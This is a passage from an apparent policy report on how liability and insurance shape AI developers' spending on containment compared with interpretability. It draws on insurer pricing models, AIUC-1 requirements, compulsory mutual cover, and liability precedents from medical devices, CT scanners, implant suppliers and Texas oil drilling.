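In the examples so far, the developer has paid damages itself, but many companies insure against lawsuits. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite studies which found that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of pocket, and that outside company directors did so in only thirteen cases in 25 years. An insured developer still pays for the harm its agents are likely to cause, but through its premium. A precaution saves it money only if the insurer lowers the premium in return. If the insurer doesn't, the developer has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

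### What the premium rewards

Suppose the developer of the business agent has to buy insurance that covers disasters in full. Like the developer, the insurer initially believes the agent has a 10% chance of being bad, and it charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. The premium is $69 million for an unrestricted agent and $6.9 million for a contained one. The insurer can inspect a sandbox but can't judge an interpretability study, so these premiums stay the same whatever the developer learns.

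Without a study, the developer contains its agent and earns 63.1, as before. If a perfect study showed that the agent was good, running it unrestricted would earn only 100 − 69 = 31, so the developer would still contain it, as it would a bad agent. The study can't change what the developer does, so the developer gains nothing from it, although it is still worth $18.9 million to society.

An insurer that could verify the finding would charge different prices for good and bad agents. A good agent would cost $10 million to insure without restrictions, and the developer would earn $90 million by running it that way. A bad agent would cost $60 million to insure when contained, leaving the developer $10 million. These profits are the same as under strict liability without insurance, so the study is again worth $18.9 million to the developer.

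An insurer that could verify nothing would charge $69 million for every agent. The developer would not pay for containment, because it would cost $30 million without lowering the premium.

| What the insurer can verify | Premium ($m) | What the developer does | Value of a perfect study to the developer ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 | Runs every agent unrestricted | 0 |
| Containment only | 69 unrestricted, 6.9 contained | Contains every agent | 0 |
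| Containment and findings | Bad agent: 600 or 60; good agent: 10 or 1 | Contains bad agents, runs good ones unrestricted | 18.9 |

When the insurer can verify only containment, strict liability rewards containment over understanding. Even if the study cost only $10 million, the developer would spend nothing on it and $30 million on containment, ten times the average containment spending under the best plan. This happens even though courts make no mistakes, victims receive full compensation and the study has no spillovers. The result assumes that premiums follow the insurer's estimate from before the study.

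A small discount for interpretability would not be enough to change this. An insurer that adjusted its prices halfway towards the true risk would charge $39.5 million for an unrestricted good agent and about $4 million for a contained one. The developer would still earn more by containing it. If s is the share of the full adjustment that the insurer makes, the study's value in millions of dollars is

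47.8s − 28.9,

or zero if that is negative. The study is worth nothing until s reaches about 60%, and about $9.3 million at 80%.

The same formula applies if the insurer ignores the study but the developer pays a share s of every loss. Insurers often leave customers with part of the loss, mainly to keep them careful. Here, paying part of the loss would also give the developer a reason to understand its agent, but only if its share were large.

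The result also assumes that the developer must stay insured. If it could drop its cover after learning that its agent was good, it would run the agent unrestricted and expect to earn $90 million. If the agent was bad, it would keep the cheap $6.9 million policy. The study would then be worth about $24.2 million to the developer, more than it is worth to society, because the insurer would lose money on the bad agents. Insurers call this adverse selection, and would respond by raising the price of insuring a contained agent towards $60 million. But the law or the developer's investors may require it to keep its insurance.

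### When a finding raises the premium

Even if the insurer can adjust the premium to reflect what a study finds, a developer that dislikes risk may prefer not to study its agent. A fully insured developer that hasn't done a study is certain to earn $63.1 million. If it does one and the insurer adjusts the premium, it will earn either $90 million or $10 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle use the term "classification risk" for this uncertainty about one's own premium and precautions.

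Without insurance, even a developer that dislikes risk gains from a study. With insurance, it can avoid all risk by staying ignorant. Bajtelsmit and Thistle prove that, under strict liability with fairly priced insurance, information has a negative value to the injurer when

saving in care and accident costs < cost of classification risk.

In the example, the saving is $18.9 million. Suppose the developer must earn at least $50 million this year to repay its lenders, and would lose $200 million in future profits if it didn't. A study has a 10% chance of showing that the agent is bad, which would bankrupt the company. The expected cost of bankruptcy is therefore $20 million, which is more than the saving, so the developer would refuse the study even if it were free. A risk-neutral developer without such debts would accept it.

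Bajtelsmit and Thistle count the injurer's exposure to classification risk as a social cost, so in their analysis a developer that refuses information for this reason is also doing what is best for society. Counting it seems right for an individual who might lose their savings. It is less convincing for a company, whose failure might cost its owners $200 million but society much less if competitors took over its customers and staff. The developer would then be avoiding a study that society should want.

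Bajtelsmit and Thistle also describe an insurance policy that removes the problem. Everyone pays the same premium, and those who learn that their activity is dangerous receive a rebate for the extra care they then take. In the example, the insurer would charge a developer that did the study $18 million, whatever the result, with $15 million covering expected claims and $3 million funding rebates. A developer with a good agent would earn $100 million − $18 million = $82 million. A developer with a bad agent would spend $30 million on containment, get it back as a rebate, and also earn $82 million.

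This policy protects the developer from an unfavorable finding about its agent, but the insurer still has to verify the finding. Otherwise a developer could claim its agent was good without studying it.

### Transparency as human oversight

*Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) works out how much a company should spend on interpretability to lower its premium. It models AI classifiers that choose between two answers, such as whether or not a mammogram shows signs of cancer. It measures risk as the average loss in the worst cases, which matters more to an insurer than the average loss across all cases.

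Let ζ be how transparent the system is, from 0 for a black box to 1 for full transparency. People who can see how the system reached its answer catch some of its errors before they do harm. If Π is the premium for a black box, the premium for a more transparent system is

Π × (1 − ξg(ζ)).

Here g(ζ) rises from 0 to 1 as transparency increases, and ξ is the share of the risk that full transparency would remove. If transparency costs c(ζ), the best level satisfies

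c′(ζ) = Πξg′(ζ),

as long as it lies between the two extremes. At that level, another dollar spent on transparency lowers the premium by exactly a dollar. A company with a higher premium should therefore invest more in transparency.

In the mammography example, ζ is the share of scans that a radiologist also reviews. For a screening service that handles 50,000 scans a year, the best share is 33%. On the paper's figures, reviewing that many scans would cost about $63,000 and lower a premium of about $1.3 million by about $127,000.

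This is good evidence that an insurer could reward human review. It is much weaker evidence that an insurer could reward research into a model's internals, because a radiologist can review a scan without knowing anything about how the AI works. Human review is closer to containment, like having a person approve each payment an agent makes. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also leave out improvements to the model itself. A developer would want an interpretability study partly to repair its agent, and their premium doesn't include that benefit.

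They assume that the insurer can observe and enforce how the customer uses the system, and say that generative AI needs separate research. A mammogram classifier gives one answer at a time to a specialist, while an agent may take hundreds of actions that nobody reads. The Claude Code experiment suggested that people asked to approve many actions may miss most of the dangerous ones.

In the model, strict insurance requirements can also hurt some customers. The insurer requires each customer to set its classifier to flag enough scans to limit the worst losses. This helps companies whose settings were far from that level, but it makes one kind of screening company worse off, because following up the extra false alarms costs more than the lower risk is worth. An insurer that required the same restrictions on every agent could similarly hurt developers with good agents.

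### What insurers ask for

For years, ordinary business policies didn't mention AI, so they often covered losses from it by default. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers are now ending this "silent AI" cover. One reason is that a single AI fault can cause thousands of claims at once. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any model that learns from data and can produce text, images, code or other content.

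A lawyer told Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators to let them use these exclusions. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described the exclusions spreading to policies for professional errors. But most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

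A developer whose insurance excludes AI has to pay for disasters itself. If it has enough assets to do so, a study is again worth $18.9 million to it, so exclusions can strengthen the incentive to understand an agent.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki credit the German insurer Munich Re with the first major product, in 2018, and list Armilla AI, Vouch and Relm Insurance among the specialists that followed. In February 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a policy for agents from ElevenLabs, a company known for AI voices. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers financial losses from false statements, data leaks and unauthorised advice. To set its terms, AIUC tests a company's agents, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and scores them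 against AIUC-1, a standard with 50 requirements.

Descriptions of AIUC-1 show which precautions it rewards. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1* names nine security requirements, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* paraphrases other requirements about data. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says the safety section includes outside testing, monitoring and human review. The table sorts the main precautions.

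| Type of precaution | Requirements in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Containment | Block unauthorised actions; enforce access privileges; limit each agent to the data its task needs; filter inputs; protect the environment the agent runs in; have people review outputs |
| Testing and monitoring | Test resistance to attack; detect hostile inputs; monitor the agent in use |
| Understanding | None of the nine security requirements calls for a study of the model's internals |

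Qualified third parties must carry out the attack tests, according to LatticeFlow AI's wording of the requirement. An insurer can use the results without knowing why an agent passed or failed. The emphasis on containment also makes sense for AIUC's customers, since many companies that use agents can't access the underlying models' weights.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, combines containment with insurance in one product. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes Harbor's plan to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk.

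There is little evidence yet on whether these requirements reduce losses. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). An IBM survey suggests that controls do matter, since 97% of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked access controls for their AI systems. But many companies without a breach may have lacked them too. If basic access controls are cheap and often missing, insurers are right to ask for them first, and doing so doesn't show a bias against understanding.

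### Compulsory cover through a mutual insurer

Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the leading AI developers can't currently buy enough insurance. He proposes requiring insurance only for the most advanced developers, and only against specified catastrophes. His employer, AIUC, could gain from a larger AI insurance market, though he says he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it.

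In the longer paper behind that article, Trout compares this with a broad mandate requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. He expects insurers to exclude catastrophes from such policies wherever the law allows, and to wait for claims before learning much about the risk. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent.

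Broad strict liability could also make insurance more expensive overall. In an abstract published by LexBlog, the law professor Mark Geistfeld points out that liability insurance often pays for injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers. Customers pay for this duplication through higher prices, which could outweigh the benefit of fewer injuries.

Trout's narrow mandate would require at least about $2 billion of cover, forbid captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure), and accept only financially strong insurers. He expects, based on conversations with insurers, that they would charge 6–10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover and wouldn't offer much more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, it could make existing insurers cover the risk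 jointly, probably at a higher price.

The prices Trout expects are far above the 0.69% that the insurer charges for an unrestricted agent in the example. Some of the difference is a charge for uncertainty, which understanding could reduce. At 8%, a $500 million policy would cost $40 million a year. If the insurer trusted a study enough to halve the rate, the developer would save $20 million a year, more than the study was worth in the baseline.

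A mutual also has a better reason than an ordinary insurer to fund interpretability. If the three developers that could share a perfect method for detecting bad agents instead contain every agent, their insurer expects $20.7 million in claims. If they use the method and lift the restrictions on good agents, it expects $45 million. An insurer that has already set its premiums would therefore prefer that they contain every agent. The owners of a mutual would pay the extra $24.3 million in claims but save an average of $81 million on containment, gaining $56.7 million before paying for the research.

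When containment is too expensive for developers to use, any insurer should want the study. If containment cost $70 million, each developer would run its agent unrestricted, with expected claims of $69 million. A perfect study would lead the developer to withdraw a bad agent, reducing expected claims to $9 million.

Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, through which insurance companies jointly cover plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to an engineering rating. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual that covers other nuclear risks. Trout reports that serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90% and gives insurers much of the credit. Their share is hard to determine because federal regulators also inspect plants, and after Three Mile Island, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations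 (INPO) to evaluate plants.

Trout also notes that insurers judged nuclear risk well when they had few accidents to learn from. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. So insurers can price an unfamiliar catastrophe across an industry, but to reward understanding they must also be able to tell a good agent from a bad one. The insurer in the example knows the average risk exactly, but without that ability a study is worth nothing to the developer.

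The plant inspections are a closer parallel, because they let insurers charge individual plants different prices. Trout suggests that AI developers could lend engineers to a mutual insurer, as nuclear companies have done with their industry's programmes. Those engineers might be able to judge an interpretability study, but they would be judging their usual employer's competitors, who might not want to show them their research.

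Compulsory insurance could be worthwhile even if the insurer never learned to judge such studies. The developer with only $2 billion to lose would run its agent unrestricted, and would value a perfect study at $7.8 million. If it had to insure the other $8 billion of a disaster, and the insurer based the premium only on containment, it would contain the agent, and society would gain $32.1 million. The mandate would therefore correct the shortage of containment, but it would also remove the developer's incentive to understand its agent, because the study would be worth nothing to it.

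If the same developer bought only the minimum $2 billion of cover, it would still run the agent unrestricted. Containment would become more profitable only at about $2.8 billion of cover.

The ban on captives also has a drawback. A captive can easily find out what a study showed, with help from its parent's researchers. A developer with enough assets to pay for a disaster would therefore value understanding as highly with a captive as with no insurance. Trout would ban captives because they do nothing about overconfident managers, research spillovers or competition for customers. Those are good reasons, but the independent insurer that replaced the captive would need enough expertise to judge the developer's research.

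### Lessons from cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers have mostly failed to learn how to judge their customers' precautions, despite about two decades of experience. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which defences worked and charge less to companies that used them, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers.

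Insurers instead relied on long questionnaires. A company might truthfully report that it encrypted its data even if it had done so badly. Most insurers based premiums on a customer's revenue and industry, so customers got little or no discount for better security. Insurers also had poor data, because companies often kept attacks secret and attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led them to raise prices sharply.

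Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way, since an AI system is even harder to assess than a computer network. Many companies also rely on the same few models, so one fault could cause claims from a large share of an insurer's customers. Insurers will probably respond by excluding some catastrophes and limiting how much cover they sell.

If they are right, the first row of the premium table is the best guide. An insurer that bases premiums on revenue rewards neither containment nor understanding, so insurance would then weaken strict liability's incentives without favouring either precaution.

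Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring certain controls. One is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits cautious insurers with helping to make it standard. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can turn on multi-factor authentication for most accounts and forget a few old ones.

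This improvement makes a bias towards containment more likely. Multi-factor authentication limits who can get into a system, and outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company uses it. As AI insurers improve, they may first learn to price sandboxes and permission limits, which would move them from the first row of the table to the second. They would reach the third row only if they also learned to judge interpretability research.

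Trout argues that even crude premiums do some good, because they rise as a company uses more AI. In the example, if every agent cost $69 million to insure, a developer would withdraw an agent that earned less than that. This would discourage the least valuable uses of agents, but a developer that kept its agent in use would still have no reason to study or contain it.

Competition between insurers makes the third row harder to reach. According to Trout, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often can't keep the benefits of making their customers safer. Suppose an insurer spent $5 million to establish that an agent was good. A rival could then offer the developer the same low premium without paying for the assessment, so neither insurer would have much reason to fund one. A single mutual would avoid this problem. Trout also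 reports that Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses.

Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, they have provided lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case a plaintiff uses the findings to prove negligence. The company then learns less about what went wrong. Trout thinks strict liability would make this tactic less attractive, though insurers might still discourage written findings for fear of punitive damages.

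Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report AI harms and to test and audit their systems, instead of waiting for insurers to do this work. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they discuss SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Trout also supports such rules. These reports would help insurers estimate average risk, but to reward a developer for understanding its own agent, an insurer would need a reliable outside assessment of what the developer had found. An audit could provide one if it covered interpretability research.

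## What liability did to safety research in other industries

Nobody has measured how strict liability changes AI developers' spending on containment and interpretability, because developers have had almost no experience of it. Manufacturers, doctors and oil producers have faced liability for decades, and economists have studied how they responded when it rose or fell. Some firms did more research, while others added simple safeguards, stopped supplying risky customers, or left dangerous work to smaller firms that couldn't pay for the harm it caused.

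### Research by liable manufacturers

Liability can lead firms to do more research, not only to restrict their products. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared what large American manufacturers spent on product liability insurance in the mid-1980s with their R&D intensity, which is research and development spending relative to sales. At the sample average, liability costs raised R&D intensity by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent $100 million on research would have spent $115 million.

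The effect was positive when liability costs were low or moderate and negative at "very high levels". Liability makes a safer design more profitable but the whole product less profitable, and beyond some point the second effect is larger. A similar reversal appeared in the model of AI supply chains, where liability for accidents that nobody could prevent reduced investment in safety.

Liability costs were more closely related to research on products than to research on production methods. Viscusi and Moore connect this to the growing importance of design defects in American courts. That makes the finding more relevant to AI, because courts would usually treat a model's bad outputs as design defects. But a product research budget can pay for a blade guard or for a study of why blades crack, and the 15% figure includes both. The comparison is also weaker because firms that make complicated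 and dangerous products may need more insurance and more research, even if neither causes the other.

Changes in state law allow a better test. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 American states introduced, removed or reinstated caps on damages for pain and suffering. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) compared the number of medical-device patents by each state's inventors in years with and without a cap, using the other states to allow for national trends. Where a cap applied, inventors filed about 14% fewer patents, or about four fewer a year in a typical state with 28. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments showed no such fall, so a general slump in invention doesn't explain the result.

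Galasso and Luo think the caps affected device makers mainly through their customers. A doctor who fears a malpractice suit will pay for equipment that makes a suit less likely, such as a better monitor, and a cap weakens that demand. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and too small to detect in dentistry. Insurance doesn't remove the fear, because a lawsuit still takes up a doctor's time and harms their reputation. One study they cite found that the average doctor spends more than four years of a forty-year career with an unresolved claim.

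Deployers of AI agents could put similar pressure on developers, but few could judge whether a developer understands its model, whereas a surgeon can see what a monitor does. Malpractice is also a form of negligence, so monitors may appeal to doctors partly because they help doctors prove that they took care. Under strict liability, a deployer would benefit from a safer model only if it prevented accidents.

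### Alerts and redesign after the scanner overdoses

The history of CT scanners, which build cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays, shows whether firms added a safeguard or changed how the product works, which patent totals and research budgets don't show. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. It had reconfigured a scanner to get clearer images of blood flow in the brain and had chosen the wrong settings. The New York Times then ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years.

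*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared eight categories of patents for controlling radiation with 132 other categories for the same kind of equipment. After the overdoses became public, each safety category gained an average of 1.78 patents a year relative to the others, an increase of about 110% over the 1.63 expected without the scandal. Measured against other medical devices, the increase was smaller, between 56% and 87% in most versions of the comparison and 36% in the strictest.

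Manufacturers responded in two ways, which Galasso and Luo documented using interviews, trade publications and applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices.

| | Alerts and dose checks | A new way of computing the image |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Warns the operator when the dose passes a set limit | Starts from a guess at the image and improves it repeatedly, which takes less radiation |
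| What it achieves | Prevents mistakes and wasted radiation | Can cut the dose by up to 90% |
| What it costs | Little research | Slower processing, and images that radiologists had to learn to read |
| Who moved first | Large and small firms alike | The largest firms |
| Share of scanner applications mentioning such benefits, 2014–2017 | 37.5% | 25% |

The alerts resemble containment. An alert stops an overdose even if no one knows why the operator chose the wrong setting, and an inspector can easily check that it works. The FDA recommended such features, and the manufacturers' trade association wrote standards for them. The new computing method is closer to a repair based on understanding, because it removes the reason for using so much radiation. Manufacturers pursued both, so the easy safeguard did not stop them from working on the harder change.

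But the harder change relied on a method engineers had known since the 1970s. They had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to compute one slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. By 2010 computers were much faster, and frightened customers were willing to accept a slower scan. The overdoses led firms to use knowledge they already had. For AI developers, this suggests that pressure might speed up the use of existing interpretability tools. It is much weaker evidence about whether pressure would produce the better tools that developers need before they can safely lift restrictions.

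In 2009, patients, doctors and hospitals came to see the machines as more dangerous, though again no liability rule changed. Relative to procedures with less radiation or none, high-radiation scans fell by about 20%, and hospitals became more likely to upgrade their CT scanners than their chest X-ray machines. Fear of lawsuits may have been part of the reason, but manufacturers could also sell safety to the people it protected. The victims of a phishing agent, by contrast, are strangers who never chose to use it. Trout argues that market pressure reinforces liability more when a product injures its own users than when it injures other people. Without that pressure, an AI developer may respond less than the scanner makers did.

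### New products during lawsuits

A lawsuit can also discourage a firm from acting on what it knows. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracked when 45 leading medical device makers faced large groups of product liability suits and when they applied to the FDA to sell new devices, from 1995 to 2020. In years without active litigation, firms had about a 37% chance of filing an application in the affected product categories. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, that chance fell by roughly 40%, to about 22%.

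The firms kept filing patents at the usual rate, and their product applications in other categories did not fall. Applications in the affected category recovered around the second year after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones, with deaths and injuries making up a smaller share of reported problems. On this evidence, lawsuits delayed the release of new products but did not stop the research behind them.

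Part of the delay may come from the law of evidence. A redesigned device can help plaintiffs argue that the old one was defective, so lawyers advise firms to be careful about changing a product during a case. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that they worried about this. The decline also lasted as long as the litigation did, whether that was short or long, which suggests that firms were waiting for the litigation to end.

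An AI developer in a dispute over a defective design would have the same reason to delay retraining its agent. It would have much less reason under a rule like the CLAIM Act, because a later repair provides little evidence about whether the agent caused the harm. The simple model leaves out this advantage of strict liability. Punitive damages would reduce the advantage, since a repair might be evidence that the developer had known about the fault.

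In the same study, Galasso and Luo show that public information about injuries substantially affects the likelihood of litigation. Device makers must report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which usually posts the reports online, where plaintiffs' lawyers search them for cases. From 1999 to 2019, however, the FDA let makers of certain devices file summaries that it did not publish, and 5.8 million reports stayed out of public view. Galasso and Luo used these hidden reports to reach their finding.

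This fits Arlen's argument about corporate monitoring, but the device study doesn't show that firms kept worse records to avoid lawsuits. Those firms also had a legal duty to report. An AI developer has no comparable duty to record its agent's internal states before an accident, so it could be more tempted to keep fewer records.

### Suppliers that withdrew

A developer can avoid liability by refusing to let its model do certain kinds of work. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes how chemical companies similarly refused to supply makers of medical implants in the early 1990s. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in June 1990 after its product began to break apart inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic.

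Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. It faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but defending them took ten years and cost more than $40 million. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of product liability suits as the main reason.

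Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits had begun. Patents for the remaining implants, such as heart valves and replacement joints, fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms' patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. Patients' fears would probably have affected American and foreign firms alike, so the shortage of materials is the more likely cause.

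A short model explains why a supplier would leave completely instead of raising its price. Suppose the keenest implant maker would pay 1 for the material, and a supplier that charges p sells to a fraction 1 − p of the makers. If the material costs nothing to produce but each sale brings an expected liability cost of l, the supplier's profit is

(p − l)(1 − p),

which is highest when p = (1 + l)/2. Without liability, the supplier charges 0.5 and sells to half of the makers. If l is 0.4, it charges 0.7 and sells to 30%. Once l reaches 1, no maker would pay enough to cover the expected cost of a lawsuit, so the supplier leaves the market.

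Research that removed all the risk of selling polymers for implants would be worth no more to a supplier than the profit from those sales. Sales for implants were only about 0.005% as large as the suppliers' other polymer sales, so the suppliers had little reason to pay for such research. They kept patenting new polymers at nearly the same rate, because their other customers still wanted better materials.

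An AI developer sells a general-purpose product too, and may face the same choice about its smaller markets. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from makers of medical software. There is a 10% chance that its model gives advice bad enough to cost $50 million in expected damages, and otherwise the model does no harm. Overall expected damages are $5 million, so the developer stops supplying these customers. A perfect study would let it keep them if the model was safe, but the developer would gain only 0.9 × $2 million = $1.8 million from the study. If users would gain another $40 million beyond what they pay, the study would be worth 0.9 × $42 million = $37.8 million to society, compared with withdrawal. A $10 million study would benefit society but would not happen, because it would cost the developer more than it gained.

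This is the clearest precedent for a liable firm choosing restriction over understanding, and Galasso and Luo say it could happen again in AI and robotics. They expect suppliers of general-purpose inputs to abandon a market when harm is hard to predict and many customers are small firms that an accident would bankrupt. The precedent applies less well to a developer's main business. DuPont sold a simple ingredient and had no part in designing the implants. An AI developer trains the model that may do the harm, can study it directly, and can't give up all its customers.

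The law also gave suppliers a reason to know little about implants. Courts generally protected a company that sold a sound raw material, partly because it had no special knowledge of how each buyer would use it. After the suppliers left, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which exempted them from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Patenting recovered over the next four to five years. A similar exemption for companies that supply AI models would keep those models available, but it could discourage them from looking closely at what their customers' agents do.

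Withdrawal may have prevented some injuries, but Galasso and Luo don't estimate how many. They value the devices that inventors never developed at $4.1 billion a year or more, which is a large loss for patients to bear because of lawsuits that DuPont won.

### Hazardous work and firms that cannot pay

Large companies can also keep a dangerous business going by moving it to a firm with few assets. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examines workplace exposure that causes disease many years later. If a large manufacturer hands the hazardous step to a small contractor, the contractor may have closed or have almost no assets by the time workers fall ill. The paper links changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky industries.

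*Organizational Responses to Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, found the same pattern. Where workers' exposure to hazardous materials created a legal threat, large firms were more likely to buy from outside suppliers instead of making everything themselves, and small firms did more of the production. Companies also outsource for other reasons, such as lower wages, so these comparisons can't prove how much of the change came from liability. But they fit the theory that a firm with limited assets can ignore part of the harm it causes.

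Outsourcing can hinder safety research by moving dangerous work away from the firm with the best researchers. A small contractor has neither the money to study a disease that takes years to appear nor much reason to, since it won't be around to compensate the victims. An AI developer could shift risk in the same way by licensing a risky agent to a thinly funded company. The ARCH Act would make this less attractive, because victims could recover the full amount from the developer of the original model.

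A 2001 Texas law closed this escape route for oil and gas producers by requiring each one to post a bond, a financial guarantee that covers environmental costs if the producer can't. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the law's staggered rollout to study its effects. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose their own dates.

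The share of producers leaving the industry rose from roughly 11% to 16%. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”* shows that the increase was concentrated among small firms. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 16.5% left in the year before the rule and 28.3% in the year it took effect. Among the largest fifth, the rate went from 7.0% to 7.1%. Producers in neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such rule, showed no similar jump.

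The environmental results were large:

- Departing firms left 65% fewer orphan wells, which nobody has plugged, for each lease they had operated.
- Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%.
- Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by 69% relative to the amount of drilling.

Small firms' output fell by only about 5%. The figure for blowouts is the least certain because it compares the whole state before and after the law, so it could reflect other causes. The evidence that the bonds reduced violations is better. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations by small drillers fell while those by large drillers hardly changed, as one would expect if the bonds were responsible.

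The improvement in Texas came partly from better practices and partly from the worst firms leaving, with larger, safer firms taking over most of their production. The companies that sold the guarantees based their prices on each driller's finances and safety record. They could do this without knowing why wells fail, and drillers could plug wells using existing science. The Texas results therefore support compulsory cover as a way to make firms take more care, but they are also consistent with the worry that insurers will reward easily checked precautions before they reward research.

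Bonds may not stop dangerous assets from passing to financially weak owners. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of transfers of American oil and gas wells between 1992 and 2023. Wells changed hands more often as they aged and earned less, and low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. Transferred wells went on producing similar amounts but were less likely to be plugged. An AI developer might likewise sell or license an old agent once it earned little, and the buyer would have even less reason to study it than the developer did.

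### How well the evidence fits AI developers

None of these studies compares strict liability with negligence. Malpractice caps changed what negligent doctors had to pay, the scanner makers faced no new rule, and product liability suits usually depended on whether a product was defective. The evidence shows what firms do when liability rises or falls, but it can't show whether strict liability would lead an AI developer to spend less on interpretability than negligence would, or whether either rule would produce the right level of spending.

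Patents are also a poor measure of understanding, so rising patent numbers shouldn't count as proof that liable firms understand their products better. A company can patent a dose alert but would struggle to patent the finding that operators misread a control panel. AI developers often publish interpretability methods or keep them secret, and neither would appear in a patent count. Wagner's evidence on untested chemicals is more relevant because it concerns what manufacturers knew about the causes of harm, and it is less encouraging than the patent studies.

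Five companies dominated the CT scanner business, making it the industry here most like frontier AI, where a few developers lead and rivals can copy each other's research. The two largest, GE and Siemens, adopted the new computing method in 2010, and the smallest followed in 2015. That is some reason to expect large AI developers to attempt difficult safety work, at least when customers will pay for it. The more than 8,000 Texas drillers were mostly tiny, so they are a better guide to small deployers than to leading developers, except in a catastrophe whose damages even a leading developer couldn't pay.

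The withdrawal from implants is the finding that applies best to AI, because it depends on features that AI developers share: a general-purpose product, small markets with large risks, and customers who can't pay damages themselves. The positive direction of the link between liability and research also applies to AI developers with enough assets and moderate liability costs, but the 15% and 14% figures don't, because they come from industries with different costs, customers and courts.

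The timing of these responses applies least well to AI agents. Damage caps took about five or six years to have a clear effect on patents, and the rise in radiation-safety patents became statistically significant only in 2013. Lawsuits over medical devices went on for about seven years. AI developers may replace a model within months, so by the time a court decides who pays for a fraud, the developer may have retired the agent that committed it. A study of that agent would then be worth little. Research into methods that also work on later agents would keep more of its value, but rivals can copy those methods.
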